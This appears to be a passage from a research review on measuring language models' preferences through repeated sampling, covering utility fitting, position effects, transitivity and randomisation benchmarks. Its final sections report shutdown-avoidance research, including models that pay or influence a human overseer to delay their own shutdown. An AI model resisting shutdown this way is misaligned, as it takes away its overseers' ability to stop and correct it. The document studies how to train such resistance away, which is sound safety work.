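Token probabilities are also often unavailable. Buchanan and Foster report that, for the closed models they tested in June 2026, Google's interface returned probabilities for the first token, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's returned none. Most of their tests of the Google model needed one query per menu, while tests of the other models needed 20 to 50.

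If a provider fixes the temperature without publishing it, outsiders can measure only the ratio of the logit gap to the temperature. A change in the provider's settings could then look like a change in how strongly the agent prefers A. The company can avoid this problem by finding the discount on B at which the agent splits its orders evenly. For a one-token answer, the gap is zero at that point, so the discount is the same at every temperature. The discount also expresses the preference in money, which is easier to interpret than logits.

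### What a study should report

Readers need the following details to interpret a reported preference:

- The model version, the provider, the dates of the runs, the temperature, top-p and top-k, and whether the model reasoned first. If the provider hides a setting, the study should say so. A temperature of 1 without truncation is the best baseline, and results at a second temperature are useful where the model allows it.
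- The number of samples per prompt and the treatment of invalid answers. Seven choices of A in ten samples fit any true rate from about 35% to 93%. Extra samples are most useful for close choices, since choices that almost always go the same way add little information.
- Results for each order of the options separately, with the exact labels and the tokens that counted as each answer.
- The logits or token probabilities, where the interface provides them. For a one-token answer, readers can use the logits to calculate the split at any temperature. For an agent that reasons first, they also need the traces.

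## What repeated sampling shows about language models' preferences

A 70/30 split on one prompt fits almost any account of an agent's goals, so researchers have collected thousands of choices from the same model and asked whether one set of values could have produced them all. *Utility Engineering* found that it mostly could for the large models it tested. Buchanan and Foster found stable rankings but unstable strengths of preference. Chawla and colleagues argue that a model's choices come from several rankings at once.

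### Fitting utilities to sampled choices

For *Utility Engineering*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and two universities collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They usually sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, swapped the two outcomes, and pooled the answers from both orders. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

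The team then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own mean utility $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the value in brackets. A high variance means that the model places an outcome inconsistently. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. If the variance of $y$ rises to 3.5 and the means stay the same, this falls to 69%.

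The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. The test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the outcome that the model usually picked, so a predicted split of 99/1 would count as correct even if the actual split was 55/45. The test is therefore good at checking how the utilities rank outcomes, but poor at checking how strong the preferences are.

The result on cycles is more impressive. The team sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether the model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Some of this consistency is probably due to easy comparisons, since the outcomes include both pet parrots and AIs' property rights,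 and many pairs must differ greatly in utility. The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers outside the A/B format. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

From this the team concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow. The claim that drew most attention was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get this figure, the team fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

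$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right)$$

Because the rate depends exponentially on the difference between the two curves, an error of only $0.69a$ in that difference doubles or halves the rate. Critics also objected that the prompt asks which of two pieces of news a model would rather receive, and that the answer is weak evidence of whom GPT-4o would save if lives depended on it. I find that objection convincing about the size of the rate, but the ranking of outcomes is better supported.

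### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Critics also pointed out that GPT-4o and similar models often gave the same letter after the two options were swapped. They thought the models' preferences were so weak that position affected the answer more. *Utility Engineering* replies in an appendix that some models express indifference this way when the prompt does not allow a tie, much as a person who doesn't care might always tick the first box. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

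Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a tie. Suppose a model always answers A. It picks outcome $x$ in all ten samples when $x$ is listed first, and in none of the ten when $y$ is first. The pooled share is 10 out of 20, or 50%, so the fitted model gives $x$ and $y$ about the same mean utility. A model that flipped a coin each time would get the same result on average.

A model with a real preference can also end up near 50%. In the table below, the option listed first gets 5 extra logits, and $x$ has a lead over $y$ that depends only on the outcomes.

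| Lead of $x$ in logits | Share for $x$ in first place | Share for $x$ in second place | Average | Share with no position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 1.1% | 50.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.7% | 52% | 88% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 73% | 87% | 99.8% |

A lead of 2 logits would normally give $x$ 88% of the choices, but here the average is 52%. With 20 samples, nobody could tell that from a tie. Buchanan and Foster's correction for position, which works on logits instead of choices, would recover the full lead.

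The appendix gives two pieces of evidence for its reply. First, the utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging. But averaging would also improve the fit if position were a plain bias, because it would cancel most of that bias. Second, the appendix gives an example in which GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o answers A in both orders when the sum is $3,000, but it takes the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Its answers therefore respond to the amounts, but a fixed position effect would produce the same pattern, because position would decide the answer only when the two options are close in value.

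A sweetening test would be more informative. Suppose GPT-4o prefers more money to less, and always answers A when it compares the car with $2,500, with $3,000 and with $3,500. An agent with a complete ranking can be indifferent between the car and at most one of those sums. For the others, "always A" would mean either that position hides a weak preference or that the model has no ranking. On an open model, researchers could distinguish these explanations by correcting the logits for position at each sum. A steady rise in the money's lead over the car as the sum increased would indicate a weak preference. If the lead stayed near zero over the whole range and then jumped, the model would seem to have no ranking.

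Buchanan and Foster gave models pairs of identical investment portfolios as well as pairs of different ones, so their data can help separate a plain bias from a habit for expressing indifference. A plain bias should be about as large in both cases, while a habit for expressing indifference should be large when the options are tied and small otherwise. The middle column below shows their average scores for identical portfolios converted into logits, which gives a lower limit on the favoured label's average lead.

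| Model | Lead of one label, identical portfolios | Average position effect, different portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 10 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.17 |

This is what we would expect from the Gemma and Qwen models if they were indifferent. The small Llama model shows hardly any habit. The last column somewhat understates the effect, though, because it averages across menus, and a lean towards first place on some cancels a lean towards second place on others.

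However, a model could have a habit that applies only to duplicates, since identical portfolios are easy to recognise. When Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs of different portfolios by how hard the choice should be, the average position effect differed by at most 0.9 logits between the easy, medium and hard groups. So the effect does not seem to grow sharply as different options approach a tie. The reply in *Utility Engineering* is plausible for exact duplicates, but neither study establishes it for cases like the car and the $3,000.

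### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of risk. They tested seven open models and five closed ones, and scored each from 0 to 1 on six measures.

| Measure | What earns a perfect score | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The portfolio with more return and less risk gets the larger share | 1.000 for all |
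| Continuity | As a portfolio improves in steps, the choice tips towards it at some point | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs fit one ranking | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | All the probability falls on valid answers | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Position | Two identical portfolios get equal shares | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Added options | A third portfolio, worse than both others, leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

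Some of the high scores were easy to get. For the continuity measure, each path ran from a portfolio that the model ranked below a reference portfolio to one that it ranked above it, so the model's choice had to switch somewhere in between. A model could fail only if the switch came before the first point tested or after the last. The completeness measure tests the format of the answer. A model with no ranking at all could score 1 by always answering A, so the score does not rule out indecision in the sense of incomplete preferences.

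Transitivity is a more serious test. Buchanan and Foster scored only sets of three portfolios where the first two choices implied an answer to the third, so a model that answered the third at random would score about 0.5. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. Haiku's logits were not available, so they sampled each of these prompts 25 times. If a model chooses one portfolio 55% of the time, 25 samples will show a majority for the other about 31% of the time, so sampling error could account for some of Haiku's failures.

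Gemma 4 had the lowest score on added options, 0.122. In logits, this means that adding the worse third portfolio changed the gap between the other two by at least 2.7 on average. A change of 2.7 would turn a 70/30 split into 97/3 or 13/87, depending on its direction. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, equivalent to a change of about 0.16, which would turn 70/30 into 73/27 or 67/33.

This comparison favors the Llama model because the score depends on how large a model's logit gaps are in general. One extra percentage point of return shifts the logit gap by about 1.5 in Gemma 4 and only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. The third portfolio shifted Gemma's comparison by the equivalent of roughly 2 points of return and Llama's by roughly 4, so the model with the better score was not clearly the steadier one. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of the Llama model on the same risk preference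 at different scales, the version with the largest logit gaps scored 0.50 on added options and the one with the smallest scored 0.95.

How often do such shifts change the model's favourite? Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs in which a model chose the same position in both orders, so that position decided the outcome. Across the seven open models this never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better in every respect. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that the researchers had designed to be equal in utility. (In their main text they write that models indulge the position bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, but the 14% is at odds with this.)

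The reason is mostly arithmetic, since a shift in logits that reverses a close choice barely changes a lopsided one. For Llama 3.1 70B, being listed first is worth about 0.59 logits. If one portfolio leads by 6.1 logits on its merits, the model chooses it 99.9% of the time when it is listed first and 99.6% when it is second. If it leads by 0.3, the shares are 71% and 43%, so the favourite changes with the order. Anyone who looks only at which option wins will therefore find failures near ties, although the strength of preference may be changing everywhere.

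For the purchasing agent, then, a large and consistent lead for supplier A is likely to persist if the layout changes or a third quote is added, but either change could easily reverse a 70/30 split.

### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues looked for a subtler kind of inconsistency by asking seven open models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 American cities by population, and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. They gave each model all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each prompt several times.

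Their test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Small shortfalls also arise by chance in a finite sample, so the team fitted a single ranking in which a larger gap between two options always means a more lopsided choice. They then simulated answers from this ranking 1,000 times and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the average in the model's actual answers.

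Pooling different wordings or orders could create shortfalls, for the same reason that pooling voters can create cycles. The team therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The real shortfall was still larger than the simulated one for every model and task they report, at the 5% significance level or better. The typical excess varied widely. On the runaway-car dilemmas, it was 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B, 3.3 for Gemma 4 31B and 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

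These results do not contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Choosing A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 80% violates strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. The paper's model also gives each outcome a separate variance, although Chawla and colleagues list it among those that assume identical noise for every option. Unequal noise can produce such violations even with a single ranking, so their test does not rule out the *Utility Engineering* model.

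The labels may also cause shortfalls. The team named the options with random letters in place of A and B, and their published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. In the earlier example with two 70/30 pairs, item A should get 84% of the choices against item C. If the model prefers the letter assigned to C by 1 logit, A's share drops to 67%. Repeating the prompt or checking for wording and order effects would not remove this bias, because the letters stay with their items. Drawing new letters for every sample would average most of it out.

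Chawla and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which the model draws one of several rankings each time it answers. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}))}\right]$$

The model draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then picks an option at random, which is the constant-error tremble. Otherwise it chooses by a softmax over ranking $k$'s scores $\theta$. The team included the random pick because language models facing a hard ethical choice sometimes say they are choosing at random.

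Suppose the purchasing agent uses two rankings. A leads B by 3 logits on 70% of runs and trails it by 3 on the other 30%. With either ranking, the agent picks at random 10% of the time. It will order from A on 66% of runs. A single ranking with a weak preference for A could produce the same share, so the team needs many overlapping pairs to distinguish the two explanations.

An effective number of rankings summarises each fit. Two rankings count as 2 if they are used equally often, and as 1.4 if the split is 90/10.

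| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method allowed at most five rankings, and DeepSeek-R1 14B came close to that limit on the dilemmas, with 4.89. The highest counts are uncertain because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but five less reliably.

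The best evidence for the mixture is that it usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and the half-lives. It also found sensible structure in people's answers to the same dilemmas. The largest human component (59% of the weight) protects children and pregnant women, and another (26%) protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component (a correlation of 0.68).

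A mixture of several rankings can reflect inconsistent beliefs as readily as inconsistent values. For example, Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components of its mixture and 41st in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

The mixture also doesn't explain some of the violations that motivated it. It needs only one ranking for Gemma 4 on the dilemmas, yet Gemma 4's excess shortfall there is larger than that of GPT-OSS, for which it needs nearly four. It also needs only one for OLMo 3 on the half-lives, where the excess shortfall is 7.7 points. Something else must be producing the shortfalls in these cases, plausibly effects specific to each pair, such as the letters.

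### Does any random utility model fit?

Chawla and colleagues present their test as a rejection of random utility models in general, but their own mixture, including the random pick, is a random utility model in the wide sense. Whenever the mixture predicts well, so does random utility in that sense. Either a cycle whose three shares add up to clearly more than 200% or a violation of regularity would count against the wide version.

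Buchanan and Foster's results on added options are therefore a bigger problem for random utility than the shortfalls are. A mixture of fixed rankings cannot represent a third option that changes the scores of the other two. Suppose a model splits its choices 70/30 between two portfolios, and adding a clearly worse third one widens the gap between them by 1 logit. If the third portfolio takes 2% of the choices, the leader's share rises from 70% to about 85%, which violates regularity. Buchanan and Foster report changes in odds, not violations of regularity, but Gemma 4's average change was at least 2.7 logits, so it would be surprising if no violations occurred.

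### Noise, several rankings or the question

Sampling noise explains why a model gives both answers to the same prompt, and it is a full explanation when the answer is one token and the temperature is known. Sampling noise can't explain inconsistencies among an open model's logits, because the logits are essentially the same on every run.

These inconsistencies are considerable. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at $\mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. This formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models' logit gaps on menus chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn menus. Sampling error can't explain the rest, because the researchers did no sampling. The estimation method doesn't seem to be at fault either.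 When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a $\beta$ of 0.0045, their method estimated $\beta$ at 0.00456 and the formula accounted for 99% of the variation. The method can therefore recognise a model with one stable utility function of this form, and the models without this training do not quite behave like one.

The wording of the question can greatly change a model's measured risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster repeated their tests with the same portfolios in a compact table and in a more neutral sentence. Gemma 4's risk aversion hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 with the original wording to 0.0058 with the neutral sentence and 0.00015 with the table. At these levels, a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20% would have to return 3.3 percentage points more under the original wording, 1.9 under the neutral sentence and 0.05 under the table to rank equally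 with one that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. Llama's ranking of portfolios was transitive each time, so its choices were fairly consistent within each format, even though its risk aversion differed between them.

Reasoning did not remove such effects in the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested. With reasoning, the position effect grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. Some growth is to be expected, because reasoning made the models' choices more decisive in general. But in Llama, the position effect grew about 15-fold, while sensitivity to the portfolios' merits grew less than fivefold. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may well do better.

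The evidence for several coexisting rankings is more indirect. Chawla and colleagues collected each comparison from a separate prompt, so no single run displayed a ranking, and their method infers the rankings from the pooled shares. A more direct test would be to ask a model to rank three suppliers many times. If the model switches between rankings, its orders should fall into a few recurring types, and a mixture fitted to those orders should also predict its choices when it compares the suppliers in separate pairs. The reasoning before each answer should also differ between the types, for example by stressing price in one and delivery in another. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at reasoning traces or the models' internal activity for independent confirmation.

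Tests that only ask an agent to choose between options also miss a well-known inconsistency. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Because the reversal regularly goes in the same direction, neither noise around one set of values nor a change of mood explains it. An agent could have this inconsistency and still get a perfect score on all six of Buchanan and Foster's measures, which involve only choices. For example, it might order from supplier A when the company asks it to pick one, but value supplier B's offer more highly when asked what each is worth.

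## Models told or trained to choose at random

An agent can hedge between two suppliers only if it can choose each one with the intended probability. If the purchasing agent handles each order in a separate call, with no record of the others and no random-number tool, any mixing across calls must come from the token sampler, with odds that the model sets. To flip a fair coin, the model has to give heads and tails equal logits. A position effect of 0.59 logits, the average that Buchanan and Foster measured in Llama 3.1 70B, would shift those odds from 50/50 to 64/36.

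Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier picks and balance them, so it can reach 70/30 without any randomness by writing seven As and three Bs. Ten independent draws at 70/30 contain exactly seven As only 27% of the time, so a model that always produces seven is too regular to be drawing independently. That regularity is useful for spreading orders between suppliers but harmful in a game, where an opponent who has seen nine picks could predict the tenth.

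### Coins, numbers and shuffled lists

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, such as the two sides of a coin or several abstract symbols. They ran each task 50 times at a temperature of 1, with reasoning turned off. They scored the answers by entropy as a share of the maximum, so an even spread scores 1 and a 70/30 split between two options scores 0.88. The table shows the average scores on the text tasks.

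| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On a task with two options, Claude's score of 0.11 would correspond to a split of about 98.5/1.5. Translating the prompts into Chinese moved Kimi from the top of the table to near the bottom, so the wording of a request can matter a lot.

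An even spread is the easiest target, and *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on many different distributions across 448 problems. Some prompts named the distribution, some described a situation, such as how many of six components fail an inspection, and others showed a short program with a random output or a list to shuffle. The researchers asked for one answer per call, again at a temperature of 1, and compared 100 answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution.

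They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model failed a problem only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This threshold is lenient enough that a model asked to simulate a fair coin would still pass if it answered heads 70 times out of 100. The table shows the share of problems that each of five models passed, by the number of answers in the test.

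| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 34% | 5% |

Nearly any single answer from these models is plausible, so the failure appears only across many calls. If a model always gives 7 when asked for a random number, someone who asks once won't notice a problem. Size did not help much, since the tiny Qwen model beat GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling tasks, while several small models passed 37%.

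The error seems to come from the model's probabilities rather than the sampler. Abaskohi and colleagues found that how often Llama 3.2 1B gave each answer closely matched the probability it assigned to that answer. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and Nemotron's score on the text and code problems rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 40% at 1.2. But a higher temperature also evens out probabilities that are already correct. Doubling it turns a 97/3 coin into an 85/15 one, which is closer to fair, but would also turn a correct 70/30 split into 60/40.

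Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, probably makes models worse at choosing at random. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work by West and Potts in which models without this training were better at generating random numbers. *UnpredictaBench* itself is inconsistent, reporting in its text that instruction tuning slightly raised the scores of three small models but showing a fall for two of them in its tables. Qwen 3.5 2B passed 16.6% of the text and code problems before instruction tuning and about 13.3% after, and Llama 3.2 1B fell from 11.3% to 6.5% or less. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes instruction tuning as both installing and sharpening language models' habits of picking certain numbers.

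Abaskohi and colleagues describe a study by Guo and co-authors in which models playing games could state the correct mixed strategy but still made biased choices. An attentive opponent can exploit such a bias. If a model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%.

### Ways to produce a better mixture

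Reasoning helps a little, raising Nemotron's score on the text and code problems by 1 percentage point and DeepSeek V3.2's by 3.5. Qwen 3.5 35B gained nothing because it kept giving the same final number, even though it considered much more varied numbers while reasoning. With 20 numbers per problem, the numbers in its reasoning passed 47% of problems, compared with 17% for its final answers.

Some models imagine a physical device to choose at random. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 imagined dice, coins, a spinner or numbers in a hat in about 60% of calls. To pick a number from 1 to 100, it might flip seven imaginary coins and read the result as a binary number. But the results of these flips come from the same biased probabilities as any other token. The model also often discarded results, and could propose around 40 numbers in one call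 before answering with a different one.

A better method is to give the model a random seed. If the prompt contains a random number from 0 to 99, the purchasing agent can order from A whenever the number is below 70. The agent then has to follow a rule, which language models do well, and the randomness comes from outside the model. According to Abaskohi and colleagues, Gu and co-authors found that leading models could convert supplied seeds into a target distribution but were poor at sampling from one directly.

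Without an outside source, the model can write an arbitrary string and calculate its choice from that. Even a biased string can give a nearly fair result. Suppose the model writes $n$ coin flips, each heads with probability $h$ and independent of the others, and then chooses by whether the number of heads is odd:

$$P(\text{odd}) = \frac{1 - (1-2h)^n}{2}$$

If the probability of heads $h$ is 0.7, the chance of an odd number of heads is 70% with one flip, 42% with two and 50.5% with five. These figures assume independent flips, but the model's flips may not be independent because it can see the ones it has already written. If it always alternates, starting with heads, five flips contain three heads every time and the result never varies. The method also needs a positive temperature.

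In verbalized sampling, the model instead writes several candidate answers with a probability for each. If a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, the resulting mix of answers is as accurate as the probabilities are, but if the model picks, the original problem remains.

These results weaken the case that the company's agent was hedging when it split its orders 70/30, at least if it had no seed or tool. Few of these models could reliably produce a given mixture even when the prompt stated it, so an agent trying for 70/30 would probably end up with a different split. The company can check by telling the agent to split its orders 50/50 and then 90/10. If the actual split barely changes, the agent has little control over its mixture, and the 70/30 split is weak evidence of its preferences.

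Training, like prompting, can produce a mixture, and one proposal in AI safety depends on this.

### No preference about when to shut down

An AI agent with goals of its own might resist shutdown because it could not pursue them afterwards. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. They call everything an agent does until shutdown a trajectory. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, such as one that produces a good report over one that produces a bad report, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

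They define these terms by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose stochastically between them. By this definition, the purchasing agent lacks a preference between suppliers A and B, as would an agent that ordered from A 99% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues want the agent to be undecided between a short trajectory and a long one, so that it chooses randomly between them and keeps doing so even if the long one gets better. Their reason is that several theorems show that agents with complete preferences will often have an incentive to prevent shutdown or to cause it. An agent that preferred early shutdown would also be a problem, because it might misbehave on purpose to get switched off.

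Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses a trajectory length outright. It can only change the odds, for instance from a 99% chance of early shutdown to 1%. They argue that it would not sacrifice anything to change them, and they compare it to a customer whose free ice cream depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

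Their most formal argument is that paying to change the odds of a long or short trajectory would be wasteful. Suppose that on half of all occasions the agent can choose freely between the two, and picks each 50% of the time. On the other half, a wheel gives each length a 50% chance, and the agent pays to raise the chance of a long one to 60%. Long trajectories then make up 55% of the total. The agent could have reached the same 55% without paying, by leaving the wheel alone and picking the long trajectory 60% of the time when it was free to choose.

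Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task. An agent that never gives up these resources to change its odds of being shut down should therefore not resist.

### A reward that falls with repetition

The training method is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent faces the same situation several times in a row. In round $i$, its reward is

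$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

$c$ is the value of what the agent achieves, such as the coins it collects in a simple grid world, and $m$ is the highest value it could have achieved in a trajectory of the length it chose. $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ gives a perfect short trajectory and a perfect long one the same reward before the discount.

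Take two lengths, two rounds and a discount of 0.8, and suppose the agent always does as well as it can. The first round pays 1. In the second, repeating the same length pays $0.8^{1-0.5}$, or 0.89, and switching pays $0.8^{0-0.5}$, or 1.12. An agent that remembered the first round would simply switch, for a total of 2.12, and would learn to alternate without any randomness. The training prevents this by making the rounds look identical to the agent, so it has to use the same probabilities in both. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability $p$, it can expect

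$$1 + 0.89\,[p^2 + (1-p)^2] + 1.12 \times 2p(1-p)$$

This comes to 1.89 if the agent always chooses the same length, 1.99 for a 70/30 mix and 2.01 for an even mix, which is the best it can do.

Thornley and colleagues present a theorem that an even mix is optimal for any series of two or more rounds. It fails for some longer series. With two lengths and $n$ rounds, the expected total is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \lambda^{-j/2}\Big[p\,(1-(1-\lambda)p)^j + (1-p)\,(1-(1-\lambda)(1-p))^j\Big]$$

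With a discount of 0.8 and 32 rounds, the settings in one of the language-model experiments below, an even mix earns 35.3 and a 70/30 mix earns 36.0. The 70/30 mix earns more because a length the agent rarely chooses builds up a large bonus. After 30 rounds at 70/30, the agent has typically chosen the rarer length nine times, and choosing it again earns $0.8^{9-15}$, or 3.8.

The error does little damage to the proposal. Always choosing the same length earns only 9.2, so the incentive to mix lengths is strong, and Thornley and colleagues need only a substantial mixture, not an even one. Training has produced nearly even mixes, possibly because it credits each choice with the reward from its own round, which always favours the length chosen less often so far.

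### What the training achieved

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents in a grid world, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality, the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is 1 for an even mix of two. They also measured usefulness, the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collected. DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. The method did not need an exact value for $m$. Without correcting for $m$, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

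In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks and then to a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. On grids they had not seen in training, the networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality and collected 11 to 18% more of the available coins than networks trained with the ordinary reward, which scored 0 on neutrality. The researchers suggest that random choices kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

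The language model read descriptions of similar choices. When trained with the ordinary reward, it chose the long trajectory on all 1,000 test prompts, so its neutrality was 0. When trained with DReST, it chose the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one 564 times, and never took a worse option. Its average neutrality was 0.97.

Cullen and colleagues then gave the model a chance to influence a human overseer. In their example, shutdown had a 90% chance of coming early, leaving the model with 21 coins, and otherwise came late, leaving it with 46. By influencing the overseer, the model could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but it would collect 8 coins if shutdown came early and 30 if it came late. This raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, although the model gets fewer coins whether shutdown is early or late. The model with the ordinary reward influenced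 the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%.

The 47% is hard to interpret. DReST had taught the model to split its answers almost evenly on multiple-choice questions, and a model that answered every two-option question at random would get about the same result.

The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses much of this problem. It tests two larger models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and replaces the grid worlds with 40 kinds of work task, such as writing a policy memo. Each training prompt offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths, and the researchers repeated each prompt 32 times during training. They then tested the models on 500 new prompts of the same type and on 500 prompts that let the models give something up to change the odds of shutdown.

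In one example of the second type, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early (60% likely) and 9 if it came late (40%). The model could change the odds to 30/70, which would lower those scores by one point each, to 3 and 8, but raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. The model had not been trained on choices between odds.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
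| Average probability of the long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying is the likelier answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

DReST did more than make the answers more random, since that alone would have moved the probability of paying towards 50%. Qwen's probability fell from above 50% to 30%, and Llama's started below 50% and fell further.

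Control prompts support this reading for Qwen but less so for Llama. Qwen tended to shift the odds when doing so improved its score at both lengths, did so about half the time when its score was unaffected, and tended not to when its score would fall. Llama became reluctant to shift the odds even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. It may have partly learned to avoid taking action, which would make it less likely to accept a lower score to shift the odds, but for the wrong reason.

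### Does mixing show a lack of preference?

DReST rewards the agent for mixing long and short trajectories. An agent trained this way could come to lack a preference between the two lengths, or it could come to prefer the mixture itself, like the agent that values entropy. Both would behave the same way whenever they are free to choose a length. A third possibility, which matters for agents that reason before acting, is that the agent prefers long trajectories on half of its runs and short ones on the other half.

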